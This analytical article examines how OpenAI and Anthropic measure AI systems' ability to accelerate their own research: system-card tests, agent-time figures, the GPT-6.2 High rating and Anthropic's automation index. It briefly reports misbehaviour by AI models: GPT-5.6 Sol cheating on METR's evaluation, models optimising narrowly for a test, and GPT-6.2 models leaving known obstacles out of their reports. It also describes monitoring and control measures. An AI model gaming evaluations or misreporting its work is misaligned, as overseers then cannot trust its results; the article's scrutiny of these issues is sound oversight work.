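OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 as the most capable model it had broadly deployed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, but concludes that it "does not reach our High threshold" in AI self-improvement. By OpenAI's definition, Astra is not yet as useful as giving every researcher an engineering assistant would be.

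The card gives the conclusion in one sentence. None of the seven safety points in OpenAI's launch-day summary, *Safety overview* (2026), is about self-improvement. The rating matters more as an early warning than for its practical effect on Astra, since a High rating would probably have changed little. At High in this category, the framework requires only security controls, and OpenAI had already encrypted Astra's checkpoints (saved copies of the model) and restricted access to them because of the model's cybersecurity abilities.

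The evidence comes from five tests. OpenAI tried various prompts and scaffolds where relevant. It treats the results as a lower bound on the model's ability, because longer runs, extra fine-tuning or a different scaffold might bring out more.

### The tests OpenAI replaced

OpenAI introduced these five tests with GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, because it wanted realistic tasks that newer models could attempt from start to finish. Of the four tests it had used for GPT-5.5, it kept the one on debugging, rebuilt the one on machine-learning competitions, and dropped the other two.

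Scores on Monorepo-Bench, a test based on past changes to OpenAI's code, were approaching the maximum. Models solved almost none of the 20 problems in OpenAI-Proof Q&A. OpenAI reviewed those problems and found that some had no solution under the test conditions.

OpenAI had relied partly on that test when it rated GPT-5.3-Codex below High. The model solved about one of the 20 problems. OpenAI does not specify how many were faulty. If five were, the model solved about one in 15 of the fair problems, and if ten were, it solved about one in ten. Both results are poor, so the rating probably stands. The flaw would have mattered more for a stronger model, because with ten faulty problems, even a model that solved every fair one would have scored only 50%.

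### Debugging real research experiments

The Internal Research Debugging Evaluation, which OpenAI also used for GPT-5.5, covers 41 real bugs. The model has to search the code, inspect the experiment and work out what went wrong. The evaluation also includes six alignment tasks, in which the model has to rediscover misbehaviour or a bad training environment that OpenAI found in a real experiment, without being told what to look for.

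OpenAI considers debugging a possible early sign of research ability. Bugs waste computing power and delay the testing of ideas, so a model that finds them could speed up research a great deal. Finding them often means reading a lot of material, which models do well, and it doesn't require new infrastructure.

Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41 bugs. OpenAI calls this a meaningful improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model. GPT-5.5 had a median score of 50.5% in April. Astra's score is still below OpenAI's indicative threshold for High. The appendix instead describes it as below the threshold for Critical, which is also true but looks like a mistake.

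The text of the card doesn't give the value of the debugging threshold or explain how OpenAI chose it. OpenAI is much more open about biology. On one test of laboratory troubleshooting, the threshold is 54%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

The debugging threshold must be above 78.05%. If it were 80%, one more solved bug would have taken Astra past it, but if it were 95%, Astra would have needed seven more. The test also had only 41 bugs. If these were a random sample of the bugs OpenAI's researchers run into, Astra's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 88%. With a threshold in the low eighties, OpenAI could not be confident from this test alone which side of it Astra was on.

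"Solved" may also mean less than a complete fix. When OpenAI broke down GPT-5.5's results by task length, it counted a task as solved if the model gave any help that would have unblocked the researcher, including a partial explanation of the cause. That standard is sensible for an assistant, because a researcher who knows where to look can often finish the job quickly, but it is too generous for a system meant to work alone.

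### Writing kernels for OpenAI's hardware

KernelGen 1P tests whether a model can write fast kernels for OpenAI's own hardware. The agent gets a development environment, reference materials, a benchmark, and tests of correctness and speed. To succeed, it must write a kernel that gives the right answers and runs faster than the baseline. It is not allowed to move the calculation off the chip to the host computer, fake the benchmark result, or tailor the kernel to the grading software.

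OpenAI writes that Astra "performs strongly" and has a useful ability to understand the hardware, fix errors and improve speed. OpenAI had described GPT-5.6 Sol in the same words, so the description is of little use for judging how much better Astra is.

The result is easy to believe because GPT-5.6 Sol had already rewritten the kernels OpenAI uses to serve its customers. Kernel work is valuable, since every model the company runs depends on it, but it is a narrow specialty with an unusually clear measure of success. A model could be excellent at it and still be of little use to a researcher who wants to know why an experiment gave a strange result.

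### Speeding up a small training run

In the NanoGPT test, the agent gets one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, and code that trains a small language model. It can change the code and the settings, but the trained model must still reach a fixed level of accuracy at predicting text. The faster the training reaches that level, the higher the score:

score = (baseline time − new time) ÷ baseline time

OpenAI limits the score to between 0 and 1, so a solution slower than the baseline gets 0. A score of 1 would mean training the model in no time. The best human solution that OpenAI cites scores 72.38%, which means it takes 27.62% of the baseline time and is about 3.6 times as fast.

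| Score | Share of the baseline time | Speed compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | Same or slower |
| 50% | 50% | 2 times |
| 72.38% | 27.62% | About 3.6 times |
| 90% | 10% | 10 times |
| 98% | 2% | 50 times |

The scale makes large speed-ups look similar. Going from 80% to 90% halves the training time, while going from 0% to 10% barely changes it. A model a few points above the human score could be considerably faster than the human solution, so anyone comparing models on this test should convert the scores into speeds first.

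The human score is also old. OpenAI called it the current best when it introduced the test, but linked it to a log dated 19 November 2024 from a public collection of training records. People may well have found faster methods in the almost two years between that log and Astra's release, so a model that beat 72.38% would have beaten a very good solution, but not necessarily the best available.

OpenAI reports that Astra outperforms GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, but warns that the setup is small and does not show that a model can "design, derisk, and operate frontier scale pretraining runs". Derisking a run means finding out beforehand what is likely to go wrong, usually through smaller experiments. On a single chip, an agent can try a change and start again if it fails. With thousands of chips and months of training, the people in charge have to predict which changes will still help at full scale,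 keep the run going when hardware fails, and decide whether an odd measurement is a reason to stop.

### Post-training a model in five hours

PostTrainBench Lite tests post-training, the next stage of building a model. The agent has five hours, half the time the full benchmark allows, to improve a small open-source model's performance on a given benchmark. The model has only been pretrained. The agent gets one H100 GPU, internet access and a supply of datasets, and it decides what training data to use, which method to apply and how to change its plan as results come in. The 12 tasks combine three base models with four benchmarks, which cover competition mathematics, school mathematics, programming and the use of software tools.

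The agent's score is the fraction it closes of the gap between the base model and an instruction-tuned reference model. Suppose the base model answers 20% of the questions correctly and the reference model 60%. If the agent raises the base model to 50%, it has closed 30 of the 40 points and scores 0.75. Matching or beating the reference model scores 1, and no improvement scores 0. Another language model checks for cheating, such as training on the test questions, and gives a run 0 if it finds any.

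A score of 1 is less impressive than it sounds because the agent can put all its effort into one benchmark, whereas the reference model's developers had to make their model good at many kinds of request. The agent could match the reference model on school mathematics but produce a much worse assistant. Scores are also capped at 1, so the test doesn't measure how far an agent surpasses the reference model and will become less informative as models improve.

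OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller Terra were better than GPT-5.5 at choosing data and running experiments within the time limit, but often fell back on a few familiar strategies and couldn't reliably design a full training recipe for different models and goals. When they reasoned for longer, they sometimes optimised too narrowly for the evaluation and got worse results, which OpenAI called a poor research decision. OpenAI shows Astra's result in a chart without comment and doesn't discuss whether these problems remain.

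Sol's work inside OpenAI suggests that a model with these weaknesses can still be useful, since it can run a real post-training job before it is any good at designing one. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol took a brief, "fairly underspecified" prompt, found the training configuration, selected the chips and ran the post-training script for Luna, a smaller model in the same family. Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, later pointed out limits to what Sol had come up with itself. Sol used OpenAI's own training script, whereas the benchmark requires a model to invent a recipe from scratch.

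### Machine-learning competitions

MLE-Bench Revised has 72 problems from public machine-learning competitions like those on the website Kaggle. One problem, from the Arc Institute's 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge, asks for predictions about how cells behave, and another comes from a 2026 OpenADMET challenge. The agent gets data, instructions and computing power, and has to build and train a model that does well on hidden test data. It can submit up to three solutions and use the score from each to improve the next.

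The version OpenAI used for GPT-5.5 had 30 competitions, and an agent succeeded if its solution would have won at least a bronze medal. OpenAI has since replaced the medal with a percentile. It generates a set of strong solutions using a harness that uses extra computing power, then ranks the agent's own solution, made without that harness, against them. An agent at the 60th percentile has done better than 60% of the generated solutions.

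A percentile distinguishes small improvements that a medal would miss. But it ranks the model against machine-generated solutions instead of the human competitors used for medals. It can show that a new model is better than the last one without showing whether either is as good as a skilled person, which a threshold based on a research engineer depends on. OpenAI says the new version gives more signal than the original but is closer to saturation, so it may not stay useful for long. As with post-training, OpenAI charts Astra's result without commenting on it.

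### OpenAI's other 2026 verdicts

OpenAI's other recent models are also below High. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), published on 6 August, reports the same verdict for updated versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna in ChatGPT. The latest published verdicts appear to be those for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI added to the Astra card on 22 September. Neither model seems to bring the company closer to the threshold, since both scored slightly lower than their predecessors on debugging and GPT-6 Sol also did worse on kernels.

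A week later, OpenAI added an appendix on dots, always-on agents that run on Astra. Each one has its own cloud computer, can hand work to other agents and has a time budget that guides how long it works. OpenAI restated Astra's ratings for biology and cybersecurity there but included no assessment of self-improvement. The omission may be harmless because the underlying model is the same, but OpenAI warns that longer runs and different scaffolds could bring out more ability, and dots provide both. An obvious next test would be to give one of these agents a week on the debugging or post-training tasks.

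### What the tests leave out

Much of the difficulty of research is knowing what to work on, and OpenAI has already decided that in all five tests. The debugging test is the clearest example, because the agent knows that there is a bug and that somebody eventually found it. A researcher who gets a surprising result doesn't know whether the cause is a bug, random variation or a real discovery, and may spend two days looking for a bug that isn't there. The six alignment tasks come closer to the researcher's situation, because the agent has to notice for itself what is wrong.

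An agent with one chip and five hours also does not have to compete with colleagues for computing power or persuade anyone that its idea deserves a larger experiment. Frontier researchers often have to decide whether to continue with an idea before they have enough evidence, and they may never find out whether one they dropped would have worked.

Because of these gaps, high scores would not show that a model can do research autonomously. The gaps are less of a problem for the High threshold, which only requires the equivalent of an engineer's help. An assistant who fixes bugs, writes fast code and runs assigned experiments would be very useful to a researcher who makes the larger decisions, and the five tests cover a fair part of that work.

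OpenAI reports no outside evaluation of Astra's self-improvement abilities. It did summarise a METR report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had tried to measure Sol's time horizon, but caught the model cheating so often that it did not consider the result robust. METR judged from other test results and OpenAI's incident reports that Sol would not enable fully automated AI R&D. That judgment helps to rule out Critical but doesn't settle whether a model has reached High, because a model could greatly help every researcher at OpenAI and still be far from replacing them.

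### Test scores and the effect on researchers

The most serious objection to OpenAI's method is that the framework defines High by a model's impact on researchers, while the tests measure how well the model does on isolated tasks. The same score can correspond to very different impacts. Suppose each of the 41 bugs would take a researcher ten hours to fix, and checking each of Astra's answers takes half an hour. Without Astra, fixing the bugs takes 410 hours. With it, researchers check 41 answers and fix the remaining nine bugs themselves, which takes about 110 hours and makes debugging 3.7 times as fast.

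If Astra solves only the easier bugs, the 32 it solves might have taken researchers five hours each, and the other nine might take 25 hours each. The total would fall from 385 hours to about 245, so debugging would be only 1.6 times as fast, although Astra's score would still be 78%. This case is probably more realistic, because OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 became less reliable as the bugs took longer to fix. Saving researchers more than a third of their debugging time would still be a considerable help, but that saving can't be worked out from the score alone.

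OpenAI's descriptions of the threshold have sometimes obscured this difference. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI wrote that High is equivalent to "a performant mid-career research engineer" and that its test results ruled this out. The passage names GPT-5.4 Thinking, so it may be left over from an earlier card. This wording compares the model with an engineer. The framework instead compares the model's impact with that of assigning an engineer to every researcher, and a model could have that impact without being able to do an engineer's job.

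OpenAI still has good reasons to use tests. It can run them before staff adopt a model, repeat them on every new one, and avoid relying on the staff's own estimates. And if a model fails at almost everything, OpenAI can safely conclude that its impact will be small. That argument was reasonable for GPT-5.3-Codex, which could explain almost none of OpenAI's hardest bugs. It is weaker for Astra, which solves nearly four in five bugs from real experiments and writes kernels well. At this level, the effect depends increasingly on how people use the model, which the tests don't measure.

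OpenAI had some of the missing evidence. It says it restricted Astra's use inside the company at first, then made it more widely available to staff as a coding agent. It also ran Astra on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks to look for misaligned behaviour, and it collects usage figures for its own staff. The self-improvement section of the card includes none of this. Mowshowitz had already complained in *GPT-5.6* that OpenAI's cards omit a lot that Anthropic includes in its own.

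Astra may well be below the High threshold, but the test results support only the narrower conclusion that Astra, working alone, can't yet do everything a good research engineer does. To test the framework's criterion more directly, OpenAI could sample those internal tasks, select the ones in AI research, and ask the people who set them how much of Astra's work they would have used and how long the work would have taken them.

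## OpenAI's automated research intern

Three days after releasing Astra with a rating below High, OpenAI published some of the evidence on internal use that the system card had left out. *Research acceleration* (2026), dated 6 September, announces that the company has reached its goal of an "automated research intern" and reports that its research organisation uses 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. That seems to be more than the one engineering assistant per researcher that High describes.

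### What counts as an intern

OpenAI uses "research intern" to mean a system that does "well-defined research tasks" under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had set the September 2026 deadline almost a year earlier, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*.

The definition requires the system to complete long tasks, but it sets no minimum success rate and no limit on how much help the system may receive. A system that finished some three-day tasks after several corrections would arguably qualify, as a human intern would. OpenAI bases the claim on "our measurements" without saying which measurement was decisive.

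OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it describes as a system that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes a system that could set its own research questions, but OpenAI's wording would also fit one whose questions still come from people.

There are early signs that Codex is contributing to research ideas. In November OpenAI updated its September post, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports what researchers told the company about where their main ideas came from. Pretraining researchers credited people with all of their main ideas for GPT-6 Astra, but said they had developed some of those for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation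 with Codex. One said that his idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

### How OpenAI counts agent time

OpenAI calculated the mid-August figure of 3.1 by converting its agents' total running time into eight-hour workdays and comparing the result with the workdays of its human staff. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people worked. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

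One agent running around the clock produces three agent-workdays in a day. The figure is therefore roughly what OpenAI would get if each person had one agent running nonstop, or four agents each running for about six hours a day.

The figure measures agents' running time, which is an input to research, although Kahn describes it as "more than three days of research output". Six hours spent on a hopeless approach add as much to the total as six hours spent solving the problem. A faster model that did the same work in half the time would lower the figure. eWeek comes closer by interpreting 3.1 as the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents, which differs from the number of researchers those agents could replace.

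Agent use also varies widely between researchers. OpenAI priced its researchers' use at its API rates, which are what an outside customer would pay, not what the computing costs OpenAI. The median researcher used more than $600 a day, and the one at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. If agent time is spread as unevenly as these dollar amounts, most researchers get far less than the average of 3.1 agent-workdays. For example, a group of ten would have the same average if one person had 20 agent-workdays and the other nine had about 1.2 each.

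Use has grown quickly since then, according to Infobae and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update, which has the subtitle *The jagged frontier*.

| Measure | Mid-August | October |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use by the median researcher | Over $600 | $2,400 |
| Daily use at the 90th percentile | Over $7,000 | $23,000 |
| Agent-workdays | 3.1 per human workday | 5.7 per researcher per calendar day |

In the last row, one figure is per working day and the other is per calendar day. Over a five-day working week, 5.7 per calendar day would be about eight per working day, so the growth is larger than it looks.

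OpenAI also reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. The company's computing power had also grown, so agents don't account for all of the increase. Support requests are a better sign of the agents' effect. Researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal support channels, and one team has stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting. Agents now seem to do much of the support work that colleagues used to do.

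### Success on researchers' own tasks

OpenAI also measured how often agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. It used an AI classifier to examine the sessions, estimate how long each task would have taken a person and decide whether the agent had succeeded. From January to July, success rates generally rose for tasks of several lengths. But over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

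These are real assignments, which makes them more informative than a benchmark in one respect. But researchers chose which assignments to give to an agent, and people learn which ones are worth handing over. OpenAI also left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. If researchers tend to abandon failing sessions without comment, the remaining sample makes the agents look better than they are.

Some interventions are a single line of advice and others change the whole approach, so the finding is hard to translate into hours of human work. But it does mean that the unaided success rate is considerably lower than the overall rate. If agents succeeded at 40% of these tasks, for example, and 55% of those successes involved help, they completed only 18% of the tasks alone. Some of that help may have been unnecessary, so the agents could have completed a few more without it.

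None of this contradicts the intern claim, since an intern works under direction. There is less evidence for the part about tasks of "a few days". The longest range of task lengths for which the main text gives a result ends at 8 hours, while three working days is 24 hours.

### Naam's 15 minutes

In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the technologist Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's chart as showing that the agents' time horizon on real research tasks, at 80% reliability and without human help, stayed near 15 minutes from January to July. That is roughly a hundredth of the length of a three-day task.

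Both claims can be true, because Naam requires the agent to succeed four times out of five without human intervention, while OpenAI's definition of an intern requires neither. The flat line is more surprising, because OpenAI reports rising success. The November update gives rates for tasks that agents completed on their own, which allows a rough check of whether the flat line is compatible with the reported rise.

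In March, the odds of success were about 0.3 to 1 on tasks of two to four hours and half that on tasks twice as long. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, about 13 times better. If the odds keep doubling each time the task length halves, tasks must be about 13 times shorter to reach that rate. Taking three hours as the typical length of the two-to-four-hour tasks gives a horizon of 13 or 14 minutes. The same method gives the last column below for October, when the odds fell less steeply with task length.

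| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Unaided success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied horizon at 50% success | Just under 1 hour | Over 2 hours |
| Implied horizon at 80% success | About 13 minutes | About 17 minutes |

The 50% horizon more than doubles, while the 80% horizon barely changes. This is a long extrapolation from two data points, and it is sensitive to small changes in them. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be about 25 minutes. Still, the result is close to Naam's number, and it shows that agents could get much better at long tasks without becoming reliable on short ones. One possible reason is that short tasks often fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as a vague request or a missing permission.

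The 50% horizon is probably the more useful of the two for judging an assistant, because a researcher can discard a bad answer and try again. Naam's stricter number matters for work that nobody checks. It is good evidence that OpenAI's agents were not close to doing research autonomously in July, but it doesn't show that they were of little use.

### Three agents and still no assistant?

In the same week that OpenAI reported more than three agent-workdays for each human workday, it rated its best released model as less useful than having one engineer per researcher. The main text of the September post doesn't address this apparent discrepancy, and it mentions the Preparedness Framework only in connection with cybersecurity.

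Part of the answer is that a day of agent time is worth much less than a day of an engineer's time. In the November update, OpenAI asked staff what they would give up to keep their frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If they meant it, six people with agents are worth about as much as ten without. Each person's agents would then add about as much as two-thirds of a colleague, at a time when agents were running for 5.7 workdays per researcher per day. This shows how much less agent time could be worth, but not which side of the High threshold OpenAI was on, because the question was hypothetical and a colleague at OpenAI may be worth more than a mid-career engineer.

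The effect on the models themselves looks smaller still. *Research acceleration* warns that overall progress probably won't keep up with measures of activity, because computing power is limited and the tasks that are hardest to automate become the bottleneck. A figure from the update supports this. OpenAI's frontier has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch AI's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. The periods and the data differ, and better research takes time to reach a finished model, but OpenAI's rate is only about a sixth higher than Epoch AI's, while agent time has risen elevenfold since May.

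Supervising agents takes up some of the time they save. Suppose a researcher gives agents ten tasks that would each take a person six hours, spends an hour checking each result, and redoes the failures. At October's success rate of 35%, the ten tasks take 49 hours instead of 60. At March's 13%, they take 62, which is longer than without the agents. Researchers do better than this by choosing suitable tasks and reusing parts of failed attempts. But checking can also take longer than an hour. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks finished may contain mistakes that need substantial correction.

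The agents are also weakest at some of the work a research engineer does. In the November update, they succeeded alone at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, but only 35% of assignments to launch a run and 25% of assignments to write code for inference and serving. An assistant that monitors runs well but writes unreliable code is useful to a researcher, though not equivalent to a good engineer. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded with kernels, but OpenAI had built tools to check those kernels automatically, and much other engineering has no such check.

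The High threshold also refers to every researcher, and the heaviest users account for a disproportionate share of agent use. If the gains are similarly concentrated, the typical researcher could have had less help in August than an engineer would provide. That would justify the rating only if OpenAI judges the threshold by its typical researcher rather than the company-wide average.

The 2024 baseline makes the puzzle harder, because everything OpenAI's staff have gained from AI since then counts towards High. The 3.1 figure adds to the puzzle because it covers all the agents in use. Many of them probably ran on models older than Astra, since OpenAI had restricted Astra's internal use. If older models were already doing that much work, a stronger one should have been closer to the threshold.

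These explanations make the September rating defensible, and the discount on agent time is probably the most important, but they are reconstructions. OpenAI explained that activity is a poor measure of progress and that people still set the priorities. It did not estimate how much engineering work 3.1 agent-workdays replace, which readers would need to know to compare the figure with the High threshold.

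### The High rating in November

Ten weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which rates GPT-6.2 Astra at the High threshold in self-improvement and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol below it. Astra is the first model at that level that OpenAI has deployed externally, according to passages Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The wording leaves open whether an unreleased model reached it earlier.

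The card uses the same five tests as GPT-6 Astra's card, and Mowshowitz singles out a "huge jump" in the NanoGPT score, which measures how much a model can speed up a small training run. He thinks the tests are too limited on their own but good enough when combined with experience from internal use.

OpenAI now has evidence of that kind. Infobae reports that in an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the latest internal model to having a mid-career human engineer and a 2024 model. That comparison is almost the same as the one in the High threshold, including the 2024 baseline. Twenty-eight people is a small sample, and a preference is not a measurement of output, since some people may find an agent more convenient than a colleague. Even so, the result is so lopsided that it is hard to argue the model had less impact than an engineer.

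In response, OpenAI went beyond the security controls its framework requires. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026) reports that, before letting more staff use the model in Codex, OpenAI assessed the model's behaviour, improved the isolation of its research environments and built Control Room, a central system that monitors agents' tasks and can stop them. The card's threat model includes an agent that alters evaluation results or misleads researchers about an experiment. Such work could pass human review and weaken the safety measures for later models. The card also reports that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

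If OpenAI had asked its staff the poll's question in August, their answers would have shown whether GPT-6 Astra was well below the High threshold or already at it. OpenAI appears not to have published any such result for that model.

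## Anthropic's measure of how much research its models lead

OpenAI's agent-workdays count how long its agents run, whether or not they achieve anything. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, introduced a prototype R&D Automation Index, which is meant to measure how much of the research itself its model takes on. By this index, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI R&D in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work that Anthropic measured.

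### How Anthropic rates the work

The index uses a scale from Epoch AI with six automation levels, AL0 to AL5. Epoch AI rates the sixty-odd tasks on its own list of AI R&D work by how far it thinks current systems automate each one. Anthropic applies the scale to records of what its staff do.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including Slack messages. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carry out the tasks and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude model judged the level of automation. The finest categories average about 40 sampled tasks each, so a single rating for a whole category would not show the difference between its easy and hard cases.

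An incident at Anthropic shows how the levels differ. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag that caused the crashes, and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours, and Anthropic would normally expect it to take two or three days. The definitions below follow Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and IT之家, and the last column is an illustration.

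| Level | Division of work | How the crash would be handled |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | No AI | The engineer reads the logs and tests the settings by hand |
| AL1 and AL2 | AI assists | Claude explains an error message or writes a short test, and the engineer does the rest |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts of the task under close direction | The engineer picks the settings to test, reads each result and tells Claude what to try next |
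| AL4, "leads" | AI does most of the task from a high-level prompt, and a person supervises | The engineer asks Claude to find the cause, then checks the fix |
| AL5 | AI works alone | Claude notices the crashes, decides to investigate, finds the cause and deploys the fix |

The real incident fits AL4. To reach AL5, Claude would also have had to spot the problem and deploy the fix with nobody involved. The step from AL3 to AL4 depends partly on the engineer, since the same model could have done this job at either level. The index therefore measures how Anthropic's staff work with Claude as well as what Claude can do, and it would rise if they simply trusted the model more.

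### From under 1% to 26%

In August, more than 90% of the measured work was at AL3 or above. Since 26% was at AL4 and none was at AL5, at least 64% was at AL3. So most AI research at Anthropic was still close collaboration, with a person directing the model step by step.

The jump since February probably makes the change look more sudden than it was, because the headline figure counts only work that passes a threshold. If the judge could give fractional ratings and a quarter of all tasks rose from 3.9 to 4.1, the share of work led by the models would go from zero to 25%, but the average rating would rise by only 0.05.

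The mix of tasks can also change the share. Anthropic says its staff use Claude for work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, such as exploratory tools and long-postponed code cleanup. If Claude led 10 of 100 tasks and staff then gave it 20 new tasks of this kind to lead, its share would rise from 10% to 25% (30 of 120), even though none of the original 100 tasks had become more automated.

Combining the ratings into one percentage also requires deciding how much each task counts. If each of the 378 finest categories counted equally, 26% would be about 98 of them, and a decision about the design of the next model would count as much as restarting failed jobs. If Anthropic weighted categories by how often the tasks occur, the design decision would count for almost nothing, because a company rarely makes it. Weighting by staff hours or computing power would give different results again. None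 of these choices is obviously right, so changes in the index are easier to interpret than its level, provided the method stays the same. Anthropic plans to publish the figures regularly.

### Claude as the rater

The index's most obvious weakness is that Anthropic's own models both investigate the work and rate it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges both the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method across companies.

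The judge could be too generous to Claude, but incomplete records may be a bigger problem. An engineer's instructions to an agent and the agent's results are in writing, but a researcher who decides over lunch to abandon a bad idea may leave no record. Even a fair judge that read only the written records would then underestimate what people contribute.

The February figure is some evidence that the judge doesn't often mistake close collaboration for leadership. If it did, it would probably have rated more than 1% of the work as led by Claude that month, assuming that Claude was already collaborating on much of the research. A better check would be for people who know the work to rate a few hundred of the tasks without seeing the judge's answers. Disagreements over whether a task is AL3 or AL4 would matter most. If the judge had rated one in ten of the true AL3 tasks as AL4, around 7 of the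 26 percentage points would be an error.

Anthropic did check a Claude judge for bias in an earlier study of research judgement. It found 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher had made a poor choice, showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's idea 51% of the time and, in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. For the bias check, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher had made a good choice, and the judge preferred the models' ideas only about 20% of the time.

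The second result shows that the judge doesn't automatically prefer AI suggestions. If good and bad choices were equally common, a model with these two scores would beat the researcher about 42% of the time, rather than 64%. Researchers presumably make more good choices than bad ones, which would lower the 42%. The improvement between models is evidence of better judgement, but it doesn't show that Claude would have run those sessions better than the people did.

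Outsiders may eventually be able to check the index. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access to its internal data, and lists monitoring metrics like this one among their tasks.

### What supervision involves

At AL4 a person supervises, but the amount of supervision can vary widely. In August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Much of the checking has to be automatic because no staff could follow that many agents closely.

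An online monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. In August it blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system scans the transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week, or one or two in every thousand, for more automated review. About 50 of the most serious cases a week go to a person, or roughly one transcript in every one or two million.

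The engineer who assigned the work may read much more of it than this. A low rate of blocked actions could mean either that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses bad actions. To find out which, Anthropic would have to plant known bad actions and count how many the monitor catches.

### The share of merged code

Claude wrote most of Anthropic's code for some time before it led much of the research. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, as a research preview.

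The 80% is the share of lines of code merged to production that Anthropic could attribute to Claude. The figure is conservative because the attribution system misses some of Claude's work, and the remaining lines include code that other software generated automatically. The company's leaders have estimated 90% or more, but their estimates include scripts and experimental code.

A line of code counts as Claude's if Claude wrote it, regardless of who decided it was needed. An engineer could specify a change in detail, have Claude write it, and ask for three corrections, and all of the merged lines would still count as Claude's. This helps explain how Claude could write most of the code while leading under 1% of the research in February.

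Many of Anthropic's staff, though not all, thought that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. Claude also reviews proposed code changes. Anthropic estimates that if Claude had reviewed every past change, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind incidents on claude.ai. It would have missed the other two-thirds, which is a good reason to keep human reviewers even if they slow things down.

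### From eight times the code to better research

Anthropic says the eightfold rise since 2024 in the code each engineer merges almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) tried to estimate how much research the extra code represents, using assumptions that not all of his colleagues at METR share.

He starts with a standard economic model in which a researcher's output depends on both code and everything else, such as thinking and planning experiments:

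research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI, which Kwa puts at one half. If the amount of code rises eightfold and the other work doesn't change, research output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

Kwa's estimate barely depends on how useful extra code is, staying between 2.75 and 2.91 across a wide range of assumptions. If other work limits progress and extra code is of little use, researchers would produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding perhaps 23 times faster. They would then need less time for coding and could spend the rest on other work.

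The quality of the code matters more. If AI mainly speeds up low-stakes code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI-written code may also be longer than it needs to be. In a METR trial from early 2025, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when allowed to use AI. Correcting for this with a middle value of 1.83 lowers the estimate to around 2. Kwa settles on about 2.5 for the effect of coding agents alone.

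The calculation's weakest point is its assumption that researchers divide their time sensibly. They may write more code because it has become fun, or build tools they would never have missed. Kwa cites a program at METR that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another. Still, his result helps correct the raw figure, because even on fairly generous assumptions, eight times the code amounts to less than three times the research.

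### What a 52-fold speed-up rewards

Mythos Preview's 52-fold speed-up in Anthropic's test on training code can give an even more misleading impression.

The task rewards any change that saves time and passes the correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, measures the time and tries again. Speed-ups multiply, so five separate changes that each made the code 2.2 times as fast would together make it about 52 times as fast.

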